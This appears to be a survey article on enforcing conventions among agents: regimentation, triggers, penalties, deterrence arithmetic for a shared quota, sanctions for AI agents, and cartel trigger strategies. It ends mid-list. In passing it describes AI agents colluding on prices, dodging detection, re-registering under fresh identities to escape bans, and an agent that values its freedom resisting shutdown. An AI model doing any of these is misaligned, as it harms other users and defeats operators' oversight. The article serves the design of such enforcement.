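# Enforcing Conventions That Agents May Break: Announced Penalties, Triggers and Responses in Multi-Agent Systems

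## What a backstop is, and when a convention needs one

A multi-agent system is a set of agents (programs, robots or people) that act in one environment, each pursuing its own goal or the goal of whoever deployed it. These agents come into conflict when they want the same thing, such as bandwidth or a stretch of road. Much of the time, a convention prevents conflict. A convention is a regular way of acting that the members of a group follow and expect one another to follow. Some conventions need no enforcement, but others last only as long as agents lose something by breaking them. A backstop is a layer of enforcement that a designer can add to a convention of the second kind. It stays idle while agents keep to the convention and acts when one of them breaks it or appears to.

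Computer scientists have worked on the problem since the 1990s, first through social laws (restrictions that a designer places on agents' actions in advance) and then under the name of normative multi-agent systems, according to *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion among language models in a simulated market. The problem has become practical now that organisations deploy agents built on large language models. These agents plan, act through software tools and observe the result in a loop, and they increasingly meet agents that somebody else deployed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a small case. An organisation gives a team of agents a fixed pool of credits for calls to a software service that refills once a day. No single agent has a reason to conserve, so together they drain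 the pool well before the reset, and every agent's work stalls, including that of agents that used the service little.

### Conventions that hold by themselves

Pedestrians can keep to the right without anyone enforcing it. *Social rules for agent systems* (Mellema, Jensen and Dignum, 2020) uses this example to explain the philosopher David Lewis's definition of a convention. A pattern of behaviour in a recurring situation is a convention if it is common knowledge in the group that everyone conforms to it, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform on condition that the others do. Pedestrians have this preference because anyone who walks on the left while the crowd walks on the right immediately bumps into people, without anybody deciding to punish them. Driving on one side of the road works the same way, but a collision does more harm.

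*Of Social Norms and Sanctioning* (Villatoro, Sen and Sabater-Mir) calls rules of this sort conventional norms and contrasts them with essential norms, which deal with conflicts between individual and group interests. Its first example of such a conflict is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two agents that cooperate get 3 each, two that defect get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets 0. An agent gets more by defecting whether its partner cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0), so both defect and end up worse off than if both had cooperated.

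Their second illustration covers a whole group. Let V be the value of a collective good to each agent, c the cost to one agent of contributing, and p the fraction of V that one agent's contribution produces. An agent that contributes along with the rest gets V − c; one that holds back while the rest contribute gets V(1 − p); one that contributes alone gets pV − c; and if nobody contributes everyone gets 0. Villatoro and colleagues state two conditions for this to be a Prisoner's Dilemma, V − c ≤ V(1 − p) and pV − c ≤ 0. A line of algebra turns both into the same one:

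pV ≤ c

An agent has an incentive not to contribute to a shared good when it gains less from its own contribution than it gives up. Under a shared quota, an agent contributes by sending fewer requests. It loses the benefit of the requests it doesn't send, and its restraint makes the service only slightly faster for it.

Not every shared good has this structure, and the difference matters when deciding whether to use a penalty. In the assurance game, also described by Villatoro and colleagues, mutual cooperation gives each agent 5 and a lone defector gets only 3, so nobody gains by leaving a group that cooperates. The difficulty is establishing cooperation, since an agent who cooperates alone gets 0 and joint defection gives each agent 1. Their example is a demonstration, which is worth attending only if the others attend. Such agents lack confidence in one another, and a penalty is only one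 way to provide it. In the chicken game, an agent's best reply is to do the opposite of what the other does, so the rule has to settle whose turn it is to give way.

Some real rules also fall on both sides of the line. *Cooperation, Norms, and Revolutions* (2010) separates self-enforcing coordination norms from cooperation norms, which agents have an incentive to break unilaterally, and then adds a hybrid class. Language needs dictionaries and schools to maintain correct usage, even though it looks like pure coordination, and a technical standard is not self-enforcing in its early days either. The literature uses the terms loosely. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) treats "convention" and "norm" as interchangeable, which does no harm in a study of how behaviour spreads, but a study of enforcement needs to separate them. A norm is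 a rule about how agents ought to act, which an agent may gain by breaking. A quota can be both a convention and a norm if the agents follow it and expect each other to follow it, but each would still do better by exceeding it.

Reid and colleagues think goodwill cannot sustain such a rule, at least across organisations, because whoever configures its agents to respect a shared resource soon loses out to counterparties that take more. They point to GovSim, a simulation in which language models draw on a renewable resource such as a fishery or pasture. Under neutral instructions the models mostly depleted it quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. *Institutional AI: A Governance Framework for Distributional AGI Safety* (2026), a different paper with the same main title, gives a second reason for doubt. It argues that human institutions rely on moral commitment, emotion and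 concern for reputation as well as formal sanctions, whereas the governance of AI agents has to rely on explicit mechanisms alone. Reputation can still play a part among programs, but as a recorded score that other agents act on, which is itself an explicit mechanism.

### Making a breach impossible or making it costly

A designer can secure a rule by regimentation, which makes a breach impossible, or by enforcement, which leaves the breach possible but attaches a consequence to it. In an example from Mellema and colleagues, a school regiments its parking rule by putting a barrier across the parking places in front of its gate. A school that instead sends a warden to issue fines is enforcing the rule.

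*Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*, by Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum, uses chess to show that the same rules produce different games when they are enforced differently. In a chess program, no player can move a rook diagonally, because the software doesn't allow it. If the same players use a real board with an automatic referee that never misses anything, they can make illegal moves, but every one draws a reaction. A player might then make an illegal move on purpose, to distract the opponent. With a human referee, some illegal moves go unnoticed, and the organisers need a committee to deal with the referee's mistakes.

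Regimentation is attractive where it is available because it needs no detection or fines and does not depend on how the agents work inside. AMELI, a software layer for electronic institutions, pairs every agent with a "governor" program that lets only permitted actions through. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) points out that designers asserted from the architecture alone that such guarantees hold whatever the agents are like, and that any verification was formal. If one operator controls all access to a service, the sensible way to enforce a quota is to refuse requests above it.

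Often no one controls a point that every agent's actions must pass through. *Governing Governance* (2017) notes that regimentation requires a hard constraint that somebody can build, either by programming the agent directly or by raising a physical barrier. The operator of an open system can seldom program agents that other developers wrote, because it has no access to their inner workings. Reid and colleagues classify deployments by who controls the agents. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, and each gives up unilateral control of the whole. Open environments have no central authority. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) finds the same situation inside a single building, where agents act for parties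 whose interests partly conflict, the membership changes, and a designer cannot assume a common objective. In the extreme case, an enforcer may have no rule to enforce. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes agents on the open internet that interact through ad hoc channels without a shared protocol, shared norms or any way to settle disputes.

Some rules also need judgement. A driver in an emergency may have good reason to break the speed limit. A court can consider that reason and waive the fine, but a device that caps the car's speed cannot make an exception. Other rules are hard to write down. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) call these implicit norms in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, and give the example of how close to stand to someone in conversation. People agree on the clear violations but cannot state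 the standard, so an engineer cannot build a gate to enforce it.

Ruling out violations can also be burdensome. Grossi and colleagues imagine a postal service that rules out damaged deliveries by making the courier wait while the addressee opens each parcel and confirms its condition. This would work, but it would make the post slow and inconvenient for everyone. They also criticize AMELI as inflexible because its designers must know every permissible move in advance.

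Enforcing a rule takes more rules, because someone must check for violations and someone must respond to them, and these duties can be neglected too. Grossi and colleagues stop this regress by regimenting the enforcement while leaving the original rule breakable. An agent can exceed its quota, but the program then always issues the fine. They thought one level of enforcement was enough for electronic institutions because the institution's designer would program the enforcers, but they conceded in a footnote that this reasoning would no longer hold if institutions began to hire outside agents as enforcers. It does not hold in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), where the agents report one another.

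### Trigger, penalty and response

A backstop has three parts. The trigger is the condition that observed evidence must meet to activate the backstop. The penalty is the loss imposed on an agent. The response is everything the enforcement layer then does, which includes imposing the penalty and may include warning or suspending the agent, repairing the harm, or restoring the agent's standing.

*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) includes a small program with a trigger, a penalty and a response. An agent called alice has three seconds to bring about a certain state. If she fails, a sanction rule checks whether she is in an emergency and, if she is not, creates a fine of 200 (a base value of 20 times a multiplier of 10). A second agent, bob, then has two seconds to apply the fine. If he does not, the program issues a sanction that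 removes him from the system. The missed deadline and the emergency check together form the trigger, the fine of 200 is the penalty, and bob's duty to apply it is part of the response. The program needs one extra condition to handle the exception that the speed-capping device could not.

The trigger depends on evidence of a breach, not on the breach itself. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* makes this distinction explicit by positing an oracle, a function that returns 1 if an agent's record violates the norms and 0 if it does not. No enforcer has such an oracle. In the paper's simplest mechanism, the trigger is a report from another agent. Any report, true or false, causes the reported agent to be removed, and all its rewards are zero from then on.

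Monitoring takes resources, so an enforcer's evidence is incomplete. Traffic authorities, for example, install speed radars at only a few critical spots, as Criado and Such (2015) note in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*. In their own example, three robots serve six offices under a rule against entering an occupied one, and only some of the corridors have cameras. Two robots break the rule in the opening moves, both in corridors without a camera, so a monitor that relies on what it directly sees catches neither. Criado and Such detect more breaches by having the monitor infer the unseen moves from the seen ones. A good trigger has a high detection rate, which is the probability that the enforcer notices a breach and attributes it to the right agent, and a low false-alarm rate, which is how often the trigger fires on an agent that kept the rule.

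A penalty can be changed without changing what the rule requires. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) defines a norm by the condition under which it applies, what it obliges or forbids, a deadline, and a sanction. One of its norms forbids cars to exceed 15 km/h on a certain road, with a €10,000 fine for violations. If the fine were cut to €5, the norm would forbid the same driving, but more cars would speed. A penalty must also take away something the agent needs to reach its goal. Grossi and colleagues observe that a simple program treats a sanction as just another event in its environment. An agent that can reason about rules treats it as a disadvantage, and has probably already taken it into account if it breaks the rule anyway. Probation works on people as a warning but would mean nothing to most software. A fine restrains an agent only if the agent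 has a limited budget, and it is easier to collect if the agent paid a deposit on entry.

The same authors distinguish sanctions that only deter from those that also compensate whoever the breach harmed. For shared resources, Reid and colleagues list throttling and a system-wide pause, both triggered by total consumption. These responses protect the resource without anyone having to identify the culprit, but a pause also stops agents that did nothing wrong.

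A quota with numbers attached makes these quantities concrete. Several agents share a service that runs on hosts belonging to different organisations, so no single gate can count an agent's requests before answering them, and the operators have to reconstruct usage from logs. The numbers are illustrative:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Gain to an agent from exceeding the quota, per round | 4 units |
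| Damage that the breach does to the other users | 10 units |
| Probability that the operators detect a breach | 0.25 |
| Probability that they wrongly flag an agent that complied | 0.02 |

The penalty is missing from the table because it is what the operators have to choose.

### What a designer can announce

The operators must also decide how much to tell the agents. A penalty or trigger is announced if the agents know it before they act, and silent if the operators do not disclose it, so that agents can learn of it only from what happens to them and to others. A scheme can be partly announced and partly silent, as when the operators publish the fine but conceal what triggers it. A designer has five separate things to disclose or withhold, and can treat each one differently.

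| What the operators may announce | In the quota example |
|---|---|
| The rule | The number of requests each agent may make in a round |
| The size of the penalty | How many units a flagged agent loses |
| The trigger or the detection rate | Which traffic pattern raises a flag, or that checks catch one breach in four |
| A particular inspection | That the operators will audit a named agent's traffic in the next round |
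| Penalties already imposed | A public list of which agents paid, when and how much |

Most discussions combine several of these. The speeding norm of Dell'Anna and colleagues specifies the limit and the fine but not the odds of being caught. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, the designers put the norms into each agent's prompt, the text that instructs a language model. Doing so announces only the rules. Grossi and colleagues illustrate a checking rule with a published requirement that inspectors make random checks every two months. The requirement discloses how often checks happen but keeps each particular inspection secret. According to *Where Reliability Lives*, the market experiment in the first *Institutional AI* paper used a public manifest of the rules and a governance log that could only be added to. Such a log can make past penalties visible to everyone.

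On one of the five, Reid and colleagues write that the conditions that trigger an automatic limit on a shared resource must stay hidden from participants, so that agents do not game them. This is mostly compatible with public manifests and logs, because the two positions mostly concern different rows of the table. An operator can publish the quota, the fine and the full history of fines while keeping the threshold secret. The right choice for each piece of information depends on whether agents would use it to comply or to aim just below the threshold.

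## Theory of the penalty: how large a charge must be and what it costs

To set a penalty for breaking the quota, the operators need to know when an agent would rather risk the penalty than comply. The first formal theory of social laws didn't address this, because it assumed that every agent would obey. Computer scientists later replaced that assumption with calculations drawn largely from the economics of crime.

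### Laws for agents that obey

In the early 1990s a project at Stanford planned to put about 100 mobile robots in one building, with members of the department programming them individually. Nobody could plan every encounter in advance, and negotiating each one would leave the robots little time for anything else. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) proposed giving the programmers a few traffic rules that would make most negotiation unnecessary.

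One example uses a square grid with n rows and n columns, where robots move one step at a time and collide if they stand on the same point. One law makes every robot follow the same winding circuit through all the points without stopping. This prevents collisions even among robots that cannot sense one another, but a robot may have to tour the whole grid, about n² steps, to reach an adjacent point. A better law, for robots that can see one step away, lays a coarser grid of one-way lanes over the original, gives priority at junctions to the robot that arrived first, and prescribes a pattern of movement inside each block. Robots then choose their own routes along the lanes. If there are few robots for the size of the grid, a trip that would take t steps on an empty grid takes about t + 2n, so a trip of n steps takes roughly three times as long.

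Both laws are useful in the technical sense that Shoham and Tennenholtz define. The designer lists the focal states, the situations an agent may need to start from or reach, such as each point on the grid. A law forbids certain actions in certain states. It is useful if, for every pair of focal states, an agent has a legal plan guaranteed to take it from one to the other, whatever the other agents do within the law. Each extra prohibition makes the other agents more predictable but leaves the agent fewer moves, so a law can forbid too much as well as too little. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly as the number of states grows. They did not think this result entirely negative, since the designer does the computation only once, before the agents start. The computation also becomes manageable if an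 agent's state divides into parts, such as a robot's position and the angle of its arm, that each depend on only a few laws.

The guarantees fail if one robot drives the wrong way down a lane. Shoham and Tennenholtz acknowledged this and left open how vulnerable a society of agents would be to rogue members. The problem is worse with a quota, because every agent gains 4 units by taking more than its share.

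Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, considers agents with different designers, who may find it irrational to follow the law. His agents are cautious and judge an action by the worst payoff it could bring. He had in mind contractors who promise a client that an agent will achieve a certain number of goals, and who therefore care about what it is certain to deliver. A law restricts each of two agents to a set of permitted actions. Tennenholtz calls the law stable, and it needs no penalty, if it meets two conditions. First, as long as the other agent obeys, no forbidden action guarantees an agent more than its best permitted action does. Second, all of an agent's permitted actions guarantee it the same payoff, since it would never use one that guaranteed less.

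Tennenholtz found that a law that leaves agents some choice can be stable in games where no convention is stable, if a convention is a rule that fixes a single action for each agent. Suppose agent A gets 3 units by keeping to its quota, 7 by flooding a server that agent B is not using, and 1 by flooding the server that B is using. If a convention always puts B on server Y, A can get 7 by flooding server X. If the law lets B use either server, flooding guarantees A only 1, so a cautious A complies. This result depends heavily on A's caution, because an agent that thought B equally likely to be on either server would expect 4 units from flooding one of them, and would do it. Some games have no stable law, and Tennenholtz showed that finding a stable law is intractable in general.

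When no law is stable by itself, a designer can add enforcement. *Enforceable Social Laws* (Boella and van der Torre, 2005) extends Tennenholtz's problem to include enforcement. The paper separates the choice of a law from the choice of a control system that monitors and sanctions the agents, and allows for monitors that cannot observe everything. The operators can therefore hold the quota fixed and ask which combination of monitoring and penalties would make agents keep to it.

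### The smallest penalty that deters

In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), Becker assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of the same time and resources. An agent with a quota can make the same comparison. Its gain from a breach is g, the detection rate is q and the penalty is F.

Suppose that the operators take the gain back from any agent they catch, perhaps by deducting the extra requests from its next allowance, and charge F on top. An agent that breaches keeps g with probability 1 − q and loses F with probability q. The breach does not pay if

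(1 − q)g − qF ≤ 0, which means F ≥ g(1 − q)/q

With a gain of 4 units and a detection rate of 0.25, the penalty must be at least 12 if the operators also take back the gain. At exactly 12 the agent is indifferent, so the operators would charge slightly more. If they cannot take the gain back, the condition becomes qF ≥ g and the penalty must be at least 16. A detected agent ends up 12 units worse off than if it had complied under either scheme, because the extra 4 units in the second penalty offset the gain it keeps.

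This calculation assumes that an agent that complies pays nothing. In the running example, though, the operators wrongly flag a compliant agent 2% of the time, so compliance also has an expected cost. Let e be the false-alarm rate. A breach now has to be worse than an expected loss of eF:

(1 − q)g − qF ≤ −eF, which means (q − e)F ≥ (1 − q)g

The smallest penalty rises to 3/0.23, or about 13.0 units, and a compliant agent loses about 0.26 units a round to mistakes. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974) similarly argues that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because it reduces what a person gains by staying innocent. The effect is small at the quota's false-alarm rate, but it grows quickly as that rate rises. If the operators wrongly flagged compliant agents 10% of the time, they would need a penalty of 20 units, and a compliant agent would lose 2 units a round. At 20%,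 they would need a penalty of 60 units, and a compliant agent would lose 12 units a round, three times the gain from a breach. Once the false-alarm rate reaches the detection rate, no penalty deters, because an agent faces the same risk whether or not it complies. Operators with such poor evidence should improve the trigger before they change the penalty, for instance by requiring several independent signals.

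The gain from a breach is the hardest of these numbers to know, because it depends on the work each agent is doing. The penalty needed to deter a breach is proportional to that gain. At the quota's detection and false-alarm rates, the operators must charge about 3.3 times the largest gain they want to deter, so an agent that gains 6 units from a breach would need a penalty of nearly 20 units.

Another option is to base the penalty on the damage, which is 10 units per breach. If a breach is fined with probability 0.25 and false alarms are ignored, a fine of 10/0.25 = 40 makes an agent that keeps its gain pay for the damage on average. The agent will then breach only if it gains more than 10 units, which is also when the breach does more good than harm overall. This suits a quota that an agent with an urgent job may reasonably exceed, but not a flat prohibition, because the fine works as a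 price. People sometimes treat fines as prices even when nobody intended it.

These figures apply to agents that weigh gains and losses by their probabilities. Tennenholtz's cautious agents instead consider only the worst case. If there are no false alarms, a fine of 1 unit deters them however rarely the operators check, because the worst outcome of a breach is a loss of 1 and compliance loses nothing. If false alarms are possible, even a huge fine leaves a cautious agent indifferent between breach and compliance, because in the worst case of either it is fined and gains nothing. The designer of an open system cannot assume either attitude, since other people wrote the agents.

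### Why an effective threat costs little

If a fine deters every agent and the operators never make mistakes, nobody pays it. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, proved a similar result for promised payments. They consider an outsider who can influence a group of agents only by promising to pay them if certain outcomes occur. The outsider cannot change the rules, forbid any action or collect fines.

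In the opening example, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent gets 6 if it has the fast provider to itself and 4 if it has the slow one to itself. If both choose the same provider, each gets half of that provider's amount. To get them to choose different providers, the outsider promises to pay agent 1 10 if both choose the fast provider, and agent 2 10 if both choose the slow one. Agent 1 now does better on the fast provider whatever agent 2 does (13 instead of 4, or 6 instead of 2), and agent 2 does better on the slow one whatever agent 1 does (4 instead of 3, or 12 instead of 6). So they choose different providers, and the outsider owes nothing.

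Monderer and Tennenholtz also worked out what it costs to bring about any particular outcome z in a finite game. For each agent i, take the most that it could gain by deviating from z while the others stay put, and add up these amounts:

k(z) = Σᵢ maxₓ [Uᵢ(x, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ)]

Here Uᵢ is agent i's payoff, x is any action it could take, and z₋ᵢ is what the others do in z. The cost is zero exactly when no agent can gain by deviating alone, that is, when z is a Nash equilibrium. Promised payments are therefore a cheap way to steer agents towards a convention that would hold by itself, such as a division of the two providers, but an expensive way to sustain a quota. If 100 agents would each gain 4 units by exceeding their quotas, the outsider would have to pay 400 units every round, because the agents would collect the payments by complying. A penalty is due only when an agent breaches, so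 it can remove the same temptation without a payment every round.

The zero-cost result depends on two assumptions that Monderer and Tennenholtz state explicitly, that the outsider can see what the agents do and that the agents believe the outsider will pay. Agents must likewise believe that a penalty will be charged, but an operator who finds it awkward to fine a large customer may not do so. A program that issues every fine automatically, as Grossi and colleagues proposed, largely solves this problem. Observation is harder, because the operators of the quota miss three breaches in four. They also flag some agents that complied, so their backstop has running costs even when every agent obeys.

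Those costs depend on how many cases the operators handle. With 100 compliant agents, they flag about two a round, and these two pay 26 units in total. Becker points out that a fine, collection costs aside, is a transfer, so the group as a whole loses almost nothing. If the operators credit the 26 units to the other users, the group loses only the work of examining the two cases and hearing any appeals. Stigler would add the expenses of the agents' owners, because he argues that the cost of enforcement should in principle include reimbursing people who are charged and then acquitted. If examining a flag costs 3 units, the operators spend 6 units a round. If all 100 agents exceeded the quota, the operators would flag about 25 of them and spend 75 units, so deterrence cuts most of the workload as well as the damage.

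Becker weighs the cost of enforcement against the net damage of an offence, which is the harm to others minus the gain to the offender. For the quota this is 10 − 4 = 6 units, or 600 units a round if every agent breaches and the harms add up. A backstop that prevents all of this damage is worth having if collecting logs, examining cases and correcting mistakes cost less than 600 units a round. Stigler objected to counting the offender's gain, and asked what evidence there is that society places any value on the utility someone derives from murder or arson. His objection has less force for a quota, where the gain is ordinary work done sooner. Accepting it anyway would raise the damage to the full 1,000 units and strengthen the case for the backstop.

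Enforcement costs also affect the fine. *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1992) separates fixed costs, which do not depend on how many people offend, from variable costs, which rise with the number of offenders. The best fine rises to cover the variable costs, while fixed costs do not affect it directly. Storing the logs is a fixed cost, so it does not change a damage-based fine for the quota. Examining each flag is a variable cost. A breach leads to an examination one time in four, which adds 0.75 units to the 10 units of damage and raises the fine from 40 to 43.

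### Rare checks and large fines

Collecting and analysing logs is likely to be the largest expense, and Becker's model suggests a way to cut it. He writes the total loss from offences as the sum of three things. With q and F for the probability of conviction and the punishment, his formula reads

L = D(O) + C(q, O) + bqFO

O is the number of offences, D is the net damage they do, and C is the cost of catching and convicting offenders. The last term is the social cost of the punishments. Its coefficient b is about zero for a fine and more than 1 for prison, which costs society money on top of what the prisoner loses. If offenders care only about the expected punishment, qF, the authorities can halve q and double F without changing the number of offences or the damage, and only C falls. They can repeat this, so the loss is smallest when checks are extremely rare and fines extremely high.

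Becker limited this conclusion to offenders who are neutral towards risk or dislike it. If offenders like risk, a small chance of a severe punishment deters them less than a large chance of a mild one, and the best policy keeps both the chance and the severity moderate. He cited evidence that offences respond more to the probability of conviction than to the severity of the punishment, which in his model implies that human offenders like risk. A software agent's attitude to risk depends on whoever designed it.

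A quota with false alarms also shows what large fines cost. Solving the deterrence condition for the detection rate gives q ≥ (g + eF)/(g + F). With the gain at 4 units and the false-alarm rate at 2%, the trade-off looks like this:

| Penalty | Lowest detection rate that deters | Expected loss to a compliant agent, per round |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46% | 0.10 |
| 13 | 25% | 0.26 |
| 50 | 9% | 1.00 |
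| 200 | 4% | 4.00 |

At a penalty of 200, the operators need to catch only one breach in 25, but false alarms take an average of 4 units a round from a compliant agent, as much as it would gain from a breach. The table assumes that the operators save money by using worse evidence, so they catch fewer breaches but raise just as many false alarms. If they instead keep the same test and apply it to a random tenth of the rounds, the detection rate falls to 2.5% and the false-alarm rate to 0.2%. The penalty must then be about 170, but a compliant agent's expected loss is only 0.34 a round, not much more than the original 0.26. Operators can therefore still make Becker's saving despite false alarms if they test less often, but not if they use worse evidence. The losses do become very uneven, because compliant agents lose nothing in most rounds but about 170 units when they are wrongly penalized.

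Many agents could not pay 170 units. If an operator can seize only an agent's deposit, the deposit is the largest penalty available. With a deposit of 5 units, operators have to detect almost half of all breaches, as the first row of the table shows. *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1991) studies this problem for people. It starts from the standard result that the best fine can equal an individual's entire wealth, which allows the probability of detection to be as low as possible. It then shows that when wealth varies, the best fine is generally below the wealth of the richest and may be below that of most people. One reason is that the authorities have to check often anyway to deter those with little to lose, and frequent checks make a moderate fine enough for everyone else. In an open network, a developer can also deliberately run many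 agents with small balances. A required deposit prevents this, but it also shuts out small users who would have complied.

Stigler's main objection to extreme penalties is that they give an offender no reason to choose a small offence over a large one. If a thief loses a hand for taking $5, he might as well take $5,000. Suppose an agent can either exceed its quota slightly, which is normally worth 4 units, or take everything left in the pool, normally worth 12. The operators recover the gain from agents they catch and fine them a flat 50 units for either breach. This deters ordinary agents from both. But in an emergency, a small breach might be worth 20 units to an agent and a large one 28. After expected fines and recovered gains, the agent nets 2.5 units from the small breach and 8.5 from the large one, so it empties the pool. With fines of 14 and 40, ordinary agents still comply, and the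 agent in an emergency nets 11.5 from the small breach and 11 from the large one, so it exceeds its quota only slightly. The graduated fines also lower a compliant agent's expected loss from 1 unit a round to about 0.3, if most false accusations are of small breaches.

### Making a charge reach an AI agent

The calculations so far have assumed that an agent wants to keep the 13 units that a penalty takes away. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that this holds for AI. Penalties work on people because people value their money and freedom, but AI agents value neither by default. He quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who remark that robots "don't necessarily care about money" and will maximise whatever their programmers tell them to. He thinks building this self-interest into agents could backfire, because an agent that cares about its own balance has a conflict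 of interest with its user, and one that values its freedom has a reason to resist being shut down.

As Kolt notes, Lemley and Casey's own remedy is to encode the cost of the penalty in the agent's algorithm. A designer who controls training can do this by subtracting the fine from the reward that the agent learns to maximise. The operator of a shared service usually cannot, because somebody else trained the agents. A designer can also tell a language model about the fine in its instructions, but whether the model then takes the fine into account has to be tested in experiments such as the market study in *Institutional AI*.

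The operator does control access to the service. An agent that needs the service to complete a task is worse off without it, even if the agent has no notion of money, so the length of a suspension can replace the fine. If access is worth 2 units a round to the agent, it loses 14 units in a seven-round suspension, enough to meet the 13-unit threshold. No one has to build self-interest into the agent for this to work. However, an agent that plans well enough to foresee the suspension may try to avoid detection instead of complying, which would lower q and raise the required penalty.

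Third, a charge can reach the deployer, the person or company that put the agent to work. Kolt gives some support for this approach in two notes, one citing an argument that producers of AI systems may be highly sensitive to reputational damage, and the other pointing out that corporations pose a similar difficulty. The law deals with corporations partly by reaching the people behind them. After two Australian waste companies colluded on prices, a court fined the companies and their former chief executives, and banned the executives from managing corporations for five years. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes the case in a survey of how people punish collusion and how designers might adapt the methods.

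Charging the deployer also helps with another of Kolt's objections, that AI agents often cause harm through incompetence. An agent that exceeds its quota because it misread the limit did not weigh the gain against the penalty, so no penalty would have deterred it. But its deployer can decide how much to spend on testing. If the fine is 13 units and the operators detect one breach in four, each accidental breach costs the deployer about 3 units on average while the other users lose 10, so the deployer will spend too little on prevention. The damage-based fine of 40 costs the deployer an average of 10 units per accident, which equals the other users' loss. The smallest penalty that deters deliberate breaches can therefore be much too small to make deployers do enough to prevent accidental ones.

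Idowu and colleagues group the sanctions available for AI agents into three kinds. They wrote about collusion, but the same sanctions could enforce most other rules.

| Kind of sanction | Examples | What the enforcer must control |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Subtracting from a learning agent's reward; rejecting a language model's output and making it try again; lowering a trust score that affects who deals with the agent | The training signal, the output channel or the score |
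| Capability | Cutting off communication channels, shared memory or tools; limiting how far ahead the agent can plan | The software that the agent runs on or calls |
| Participation | Restricting the agent to low-value transactions or a test market; removing it for a fixed period; barring it permanently | Admission to the system |

As evidence that sanctions on rewards can work, Idowu and colleagues cite a simulation by Chica and colleagues of two-sided platforms, which are businesses that connect two groups of users. The platforms set their prices by Q-learning, a method in which a program learns from experience how much each action tends to bring in. With no penalty, they learned to keep prices high without any explicit agreement. The researchers then changed the learning rule to penalize a platform whenever its price exceeded the market average. Collusion fell sharply as they raised the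 penalty, and nearly vanished when it was large. The result fits the deterrence inequality, but an operator facing other people's agents cannot write a penalty into their learning rules or apply it to every violation, as the researchers could.

In work on combining fines with imprisonment, Polinsky and Shavell found it desirable to use fines to the greatest feasible extent before possibly adding prison. Suspending an AI agent resembles imprisonment in that the agent's work stops and nobody else receives its value, unless other users needed the capacity. An operator would therefore take what it can from the deposit first and suspend an agent only if its deposit is too small.

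Idowu and colleagues also suggest escalation, which makes sanctions harsher after repeated violations or when the evidence is stronger. Repeated flags are informative even when the test is poor. Suppose the operators suspend an agent only after a second flag within ten rounds. An agent that breaches in every round has about a 76% chance of reaching two flags, while an agent that always complies has less than a 2% chance. These figures assume that errors are independent from round to round, so they understate the risk to a compliant agent whose unusual but legitimate traffic repeatedly triggers the same false alarm. Idowu and colleagues also warn that aggressive sanctions can make agents so cautious that they give up legitimate cooperation. Under a quota, such an agent would leave part of its allowance unused to stay clear of the threshold.

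Sanctions based on an agent's record work only if the agent keeps the same identity. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer can copy an agent, restart it or change its parameters by 1% at almost no cost, and present the result as a new agent with a clean history. A ban then costs the developer no more than the price of a new identity. If registering a new agent costs 1 unit, even a permanent ban falls far below the 13-unit penalty that the quota needs. The operators could require a deposit of at least 13 units for each new agent, or tie every agent to a deployer that cannot change its own identity so easily.

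## Theory of the trigger and the response: acting on uncertain evidence

A fine requires an operator who can trace a breach to one agent and charge it. Members of an illegal cartel have no such operator, since no court will enforce their agreement to sell less and keep prices high. Economists developed much of the theory of triggers to explain how cartels survive anyway. In their models, the members enforce the agreement themselves: they stop cooperating for a while when the evidence suggests a breach. The same reasoning applies to any agents that interact repeatedly and see some evidence of what the others did.

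### Ending cooperation for good

Under permanent reversion, every agent keeps to the convention until someone breaks it, and from then on nobody keeps to it. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, analysed this threat for competing firms. Whether it deters a breach depends on how much an agent cares about later rounds. Let d be the most an agent can gain from a single breach, v its payoff per round while the convention holds, and w its payoff per round after the collapse. The discount factor δ is the value an agent puts on a unit next round compared with a unit now. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, gives a condition equivalent to

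d ≤ δ(v − w)/(1 − δ)

In the quota example, a breach gains an agent 4 units. If every agent breaches, each gains 4 from its own excess and loses 10 to everyone else's, so the collapse leaves each agent 6 units a round worse off. The threat works if δ is at least 0.4. Nobody has to collect a fine. The threat is credible because an agent that kept complying alone after the collapse would give up 4 units a round and get nothing in return. If every agent sees every breach, the condition is the same for ten agents as for a thousand.

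Under this scheme, false alarms can end cooperation even when every agent complies. Suppose the operators wrongly flag each of ten compliant agents in 2% of rounds. The chance of at least one flag in a round is then 18%, so cooperation ends after five or six rounds on average. With 100 agents, the chance that it ends in the first round is 87%. Once it ends, every agent loses 6 units a round forever because of a mistake in the logs.

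### A threshold and a punishment phase that ends

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied a cartel with evidence of this kind. Each firm knows its own output and the market price but cannot see what the others produce. The price depends on total output and on random changes in demand, which no firm observes. A low price may therefore mean that somebody overproduced or that customers bought less. The firms' strategy has four steps:

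1. Each firm produces its agreed, restricted share.
2. After every period, the firms compare the market price with a trigger price that they agreed in advance.
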